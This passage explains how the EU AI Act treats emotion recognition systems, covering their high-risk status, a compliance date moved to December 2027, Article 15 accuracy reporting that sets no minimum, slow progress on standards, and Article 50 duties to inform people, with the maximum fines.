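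Other emotion recognition systems are on the Act's high-risk list. Their providers originally had until August 2026 to comply, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Except for systems intended for public authorities, those already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Providers can't avoid these rules by renaming the output. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines treat detecting an "angry attitude" as equivalent to detecting an "angry emotion".

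The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifetime, and the instructions for use must state the level and the measure. It sets no minimum and doesn't specify which measure to use. On its wording alone, a provider could declare a weighted accuracy of 78% on IEMOCAP, but a call centre could not work out from that figure how many of its anger alerts would be false.

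Standards may eventually make the duty more precise. In an October 2026 update of *AI Act* (2025), the European Parliament's research service found that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared and the others were still in development. Until they appear, buyers can ask in their contracts for recall, precision and the share of each emotion in the test data.

Under the EU AI Act, organisations that use emotion recognition must already tell people that the system is operating, though this rule doesn't require them to explain its purpose. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine as 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duty covers recordings analysed later as well as live speech, so a company planning a local test on stored calls should check first whether it has to inform the callers.
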